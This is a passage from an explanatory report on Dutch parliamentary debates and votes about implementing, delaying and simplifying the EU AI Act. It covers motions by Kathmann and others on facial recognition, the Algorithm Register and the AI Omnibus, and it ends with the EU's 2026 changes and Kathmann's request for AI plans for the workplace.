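The register contained 1,000 algorithms in September 2025, the Ministerie van BZK wrote. No later total is available, so it is unclear how full the register is in late 2026 or whether ministries met the target for high-risk AI. Even a current total would not be enough to tell, because there is no complete count of the algorithms that public bodies use. The 1,000 also cannot be compared with the auditors' 433, since the register includes algorithms that are not AI.

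### Facial recognition

Kathmann's position on facial recognition is better documented than her position on any other practice that the Act bans or restricts. She tabled two motions about facial recognition on 16 May 2024, both based on privacy law.

The first concerned public and private organisations in general. Kathmann cited an AP analysis that facial recognition is illegal in most cases, and said organisations were using it anyway. She asked the government to map its use, quickly create a legal basis for desirable uses, and end the rest. She also wanted the government to look into requiring a licence for facial recognition in public spaces.

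Alexandra van Huffelen, Szabó's predecessor, advised against the motion because the Ministry of Justice and Security was already working on the subject. Kathmann told the Tweede Kamer that the ministry dealt with the police, but she was talking about municipalities and tobacco shops. Van Huffelen agreed that the authorities had to act against illegal use but did not change her advice.

The second motion was about the police, who were using facial recognition under their own framework. Kathmann considered the limits a political choice and asked for a proper legal basis. Until then, the police should not expand their use of facial recognition and would have to enter new applications in the Algorithm Register. Van Huffelen left the decision on this motion to the House. The government was therefore willing to accept compulsory registration for one sensitive use, six months before it advised against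 requiring registration for all AI. How the House voted on the two motions is unclear.

When Kathmann argued for motion 68 that November, she took her deadline from the bans, but her examples were systems that the auditors list as high-risk, not banned. She told the Tweede Kamer about AI that compares fingerprints, translates interviews with refugees and predicts who will get into debt.

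## Whether the rules should be delayed or simplified

The fingerprint and debt-prediction systems in Kathmann's examples fall under the Act's high-risk rules, and from May 2025 other members of the House tried to postpone those rules. In *Motie van de leden Martens-America en Vermeer*, Martens-America (VVD) and Vermeer (BBB) (2025) asked the government on 14 May to take the lead in Europe on an "omnibus", a single package of amendments to several digital laws. They wanted simpler rules, less paperwork and, "where relevant", pauses in implementation, with explicit attention to the AI Act. They cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who had warned in his report on Europe's competitiveness that the Act could undermine AI development in the EU.

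A day later Kathmann tabled motion 324, requesting an independent check before the Netherlands agreed to changes in European privacy and data law. The motion did not mention the AI Act, but the subjects overlap because companies train AI on personal data. Kathmann argued that the EU could cut red tape without weakening the law. Her examples were the one-stop shop, which lets a company deal with one lead privacy supervisor in Europe, and the Business Wallet, a planned digital identity for companies.

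The House voted on both motions on 20 May. It adopted the one by Martens-America and Vermeer, with GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, the SP, the Party for the Animals and DENK against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport van Mario Draghi over het concurrentievermogen van Europa* (2025). It rejected Kathmann's motion, even though Struycken had left the decision to the House. The groups that voted for it had won 74 of the 150 seats in 2023, two short of a majority.

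Volt, NSC, the ChristenUnie, the SGP and JA21 voted for both motions, so they evidently saw no conflict between simpler rules and a check on privacy. The VVD, the CDA, the BBB, the PVV and FVD voted for simplification and against the check.

The adopted motion led to little at first. In June 2025 the Netherlands "paid attention" to it under an agenda item on simplification at the Telecom Council, where EU ministers discuss digital policy. A Dutch government note then advised the minister to tell the House that this had dealt with the motion.

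### Valize's pause and Karremans's help desk

On 2 September 2025, Valize of the PVV asked the government, in *Motie van het lid Valize* (2025), to press in Brussels for a temporary pause in the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. He wanted the EU to provide clear technical and legal frameworks before the rules were enforced. He noted that dozens of European technology companies and other parties had called for a two-year pause. The duties for general-purpose models had already applied for a month, so the EU would have had to suspend them.

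Valize's main argument to the Tweede Kamer was that companies might have to invest twice. The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, and European standards are supposed to specify how. A company that cannot wait for the standards has to work from its own reading of the law, and must invest again if the standards differ from that reading. He also feared dependence on particular suppliers, a disadvantage against competitors, and penalties, and thought that together these could cause companies to fail.

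Karremans, the Minister of Economic Affairs, had put the question to AI entrepreneurs himself. They told him that the vagueness of some of the Act's terms, which left them unsure whether they complied, was more of a problem than the Act itself. He concluded that stopping now would leave most of the Act in place without making its terms any clearer. He preferred to clarify the terms at European level and to open a help desk at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO), or expand an existing one, where companies could describe what they were doing and ask whether it was allowed. He also counted on regulatory sandboxes, and mentioned that Kathmann had asked for them.

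But he thought Valize had a valid point and did not rule out arguing for a pause later. He wavered between advising against the motion and calling it premature, and let Valize choose. Valize chose "premature". The House rejected the motion on 9 September. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025), only the VVD, the BBB, JA21, FVD and the PVV were in favour. The CDA, NSC, the SGP, the ChristenUnie and Volt had accepted pauses "where relevant" in May but did not support this one.

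Kathmann spoke directly after Valize and did not answer him. She talked about the United States, where President Trump had threatened the week before to impose sanctions on countries that restrain big technology companies. She called the AI Act one of the first cautious steps towards a better digital world and told the Tweede Kamer that her party refused to let Europe become an American "data colony". She asked whether Karremans would dare to fight for what Europe had decided democratically, and whether dependence on Microsoft, Google and Amazon limited his options.

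Karremans largely agreed with her about American pressure. He said the Netherlands had always insisted in the trade talks that Europe's digital laws were not negotiable, and that it fully supported enforcing them against big technology companies. He saw no sign yet of new sanctions, and would not speculate based on one social media post.

### Time or guidance

Valize and Karremans described the same complaint, that companies do not know what the Act requires of them, but proposed different solutions. Valize wanted a pause, which prevents double investment only if the standards are finished before it ends. Otherwise, companies face the same problem two years later. Karremans wanted to offer guidance through a help desk, which helps sooner. But a help desk cannot write the missing standards, and the Netherlands had not yet appointed the supervisors who would decide whether its advice was right.

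On this point Kathmann is closer to Karremans than to Valize. Her sandbox motion asked for early guidance, and motion 324 acknowledged that legal uncertainty was a problem. She differs from both more in whom she worries about. Valize is concerned that going ahead would disadvantage companies that comply early, while Kathmann's group asked the government in January 2026 whether delay would let organisations use risky and influential systems for longer. For instance, a job applicant rejected with the help of such a system would have to wait longer for the right to be told about it.

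Neither Valize nor Kathmann gave a figure for these costs in September. Her argument about American power is also a weak response to his, because the high-risk duties apply to small Dutch software companies as well as to Google.

### The December votes

The European Commission presented its omnibus as two proposals on 19 November 2025. The AI Omnibus would amend the AI Act, and the Digital Omnibus would mainly amend the laws on privacy, data and cybersecurity. Van Weel (2025) sent the House the cabinet's assessment of both proposals on 12 December, in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*.

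Under the AI Omnibus as proposed, once the Commission decided that enough support, such as standards, was available, the high-risk rules would start six months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for products. If the Commission took no decision, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, delays of 16 and 12 months. This came close to what Valize had asked for, since it tied the start of the rules to the availability of tools for complying with them.

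The Commission also wanted to scrap a registration duty. If the maker of a system on the high-risk list decides that it poses no significant risk, the high-risk rules don't apply, but the maker must still register the system in a public database. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data and making it easier to train AI models on such data.

Kathmann responded on 2 December, in the motion with Dassen of Volt. They complained that weaker rules would mainly serve American technology giants, and wanted the Netherlands to set two conditions in Brussels. It had to be clear that citizens' fundamental rights would remain equally well protected, and technology companies should never be allowed to collect Europeans' data to train AI models without consent. They wrote that companies had already tried this on WhatsApp, LinkedIn and Instagram.

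Karremans advised against the motion. He shared the concern about fundamental rights and promised to raise it in Brussels, but he objected to the condition about consent. He told the House during the debate that it was desirable to have data available for developing AI in Europe, as long as companies stayed within privacy law, because AI could raise productivity in a tight labour market (Tweede Kamer, *Telecomraad d.d. 5 december 2025*, 2025).

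Kathmann and Dassen presented the motion as a defence against weaker rules, but its consent condition was stricter than existing law. Companies can already train models on personal data without consent in some cases, if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

Jansen of FVD wanted to change the Act itself. In *Motie van het lid Frederik Jansen* (2025), he argued that its paperwork weighed disproportionately on small companies, which he said produced most innovation, and that American companies had no such duties. He considered the threshold for high-risk systems extraordinarily low and asked the government to have it raised. The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk makes the threshold higher than he suggested, though a small company still has to work out whether its system qualifies. Karremans advised against the motion because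 the EU had only just agreed the requirements, which he found proportionate, but he did not rule out a later change.

Vermeer asked the government to support the Omnibus fully and extend the delay. In a letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken on 3 December, Karremans replied that the Commission was already postponing the Act for longer than the cabinet thought necessary, and that further delay would create more uncertainty for businesses. Vermeer then removed "fully" and the request for an extension.

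The House voted the same day. The table is based on the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Telecomraad d.d. 5 december 2025* (2025) and counts the seats that the groups in favour won in the October 2025 election.

| Motion | Request | Karremans's assessment | Seats in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kathmann and Dassen | Set conditions on rights and consent | Advised against | 87 | Adopted |
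| Flach and Vermeer | Simplify privacy law | Left to the House | 117 | Adopted |
| Jansen | Raise the high-risk threshold | Advised against | 45 | Rejected |
| Jansen | Create a legal basis for training AI on public data | Superfluous | 46 | Rejected |
| Vermeer, as changed | Support the Omnibus and clarify the delay | Advised against, before the change | 71 | Rejected |

Kathmann needed the PVV's 26 seats to win this vote, as her motion would have had only 61 without them. In the same session the PVV voted for Jansen's motion to allow training on public data, which is hard to combine with a rule that companies may never do so without consent. D66 and 50PLUS also backed both Kathmann's conditions and the motion by Flach of the SGP and Vermeer to simplify privacy law. Her majority was therefore not very solid, and it did not show that most members shared her view of the Omnibus.

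The VVD had supported Valize's pause but voted against raising the high-risk threshold. It was willing to give companies more time, but apparently not to remove systems from the high-risk category.

### What the government did with the motion

At the Telecom Council on 5 December, the Netherlands welcomed the Omnibus, warned that the changes to privacy law were fundamental, and asked for one fixed starting date for the AI Act rules. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken reported this to the House in January 2026. The cabinet believed that a moving date gave companies less certainty.

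Kathmann's group asked in writing how the government was carrying out her motion and what its red lines were. State secretary Aerdts replied on 9 March 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The cabinet was urging the Commission to analyse the effects on fundamental rights more fully, wanted the European privacy supervisors' advice to count in the negotiations, and had submitted amendments. Aerdts named no red lines and said the cabinet would judge the final result as a whole. Aerdts did not mention the consent condition when describing the motion, and said elsewhere in the reply only that wider use of sensitive data for training would require sufficient safeguards.

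GroenLinks-PvdA opposed the delay altogether. Aerdts would have preferred quick guidance to a postponement, and wanted a shorter delay for the listed uses, but had too little support from other member states. She added that high-risk rules do not necessarily reduce risks if organisations do not know how to follow them. That is reasonable, but it applies less to duties that need no technical standard, such as telling people that a system is helping to decide about them.

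Aerdts and Kathmann's group agreed that the registration duty should stay. The cabinet objected to scrapping it because that would make supervision harder and save companies very little, and it expected enough support in the Council to keep the duty.

### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, where member states vote, approved it on 29 June. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) dates the Omnibus's entry into force to 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

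The EU adopted the fixed dates the Netherlands wanted, but not the shorter delay. It chose 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, and dropped the link to the availability of standards. The rules now start on those dates even if the standards aren't ready, so companies have more time but could still face the double investment that Valize described. The delay does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which Valize had also wanted to pause.

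The EU loosened some other rules and tightened a few. The Council's statement, published by the EU's diplomatic service as the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes these changes:

- The Act bans AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from December 2026.
- Makers of systems that generate content have until 2 December 2026 to make it recognisable as artificial, which is earlier than the Commission had proposed.
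- The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, for which the Commission can set AI requirements under the machinery rules.
- Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up a regulatory sandbox, almost a year and a half after the date in Kathmann's motion.

The EU also gave organisations more room to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The Dutch cabinet had wanted to limit this to what is strictly necessary, and the government expected enough support for that, according to its note from the negotiations.

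The delay was convenient for the Dutch government because the duties for the listed high-risk uses would otherwise have started in August 2026, when the Netherlands had no supervisor with the power to enforce them.

The plans for privacy law, including training on personal data, were not part of this deal. On 3 June 2026, in the debate printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad (formeel) d.d. 9 juni 2026* (2026), Aerdts said that the EU was still negotiating the Digital Omnibus. Van den Berg of the right-wing party JA21 filed a motion asking the government to keep fundamental changes to privacy law out of it until there had been an independent impact assessment. Kathmann had proposed something close to this in motion 324 a year earlier. Aerdts called Van den Berg's motion superfluous because the cabinet already took that position. She said the cabinet had argued for an impact assessment throughout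 but had lost that discussion in Europe.

### AI at work

Kathmann has also asked for limits on AI that the Act does not set. In *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Patijn*, Kathmann and Patijn (2026) asked the government on 8 April 2026 to draw up a plan for each economic sector with employers and workers by the end of the year. The plans would set out how AI could improve work, what say employees should have, and which uses were "undesirable or disruptive" and should be kept out.

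Aerdts advised against the motion because she thought the sectors should be responsible for such plans. She said in the Tweede Kamer's debate *Mededeling Apply AI-strategie* that the AI Act and privacy law already contained rules on which AI to keep out. She promised to talk to the Social and Economic Council, which advises the government on labour questions, and to report back to the House. The outcome of the vote is unclear.

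Aerdts's answer covers only part of Kathmann's request. The Act bans some uses of AI at work, such as reading employees' emotions in most cases, and treats systems that select or assess staff as high-risk, but its rules do not depend on whether a system causes job losses. When Aerdts referred Kathmann to the Act, the EU was also negotiating to postpone the Act's high-risk rules for employment until December 2027.
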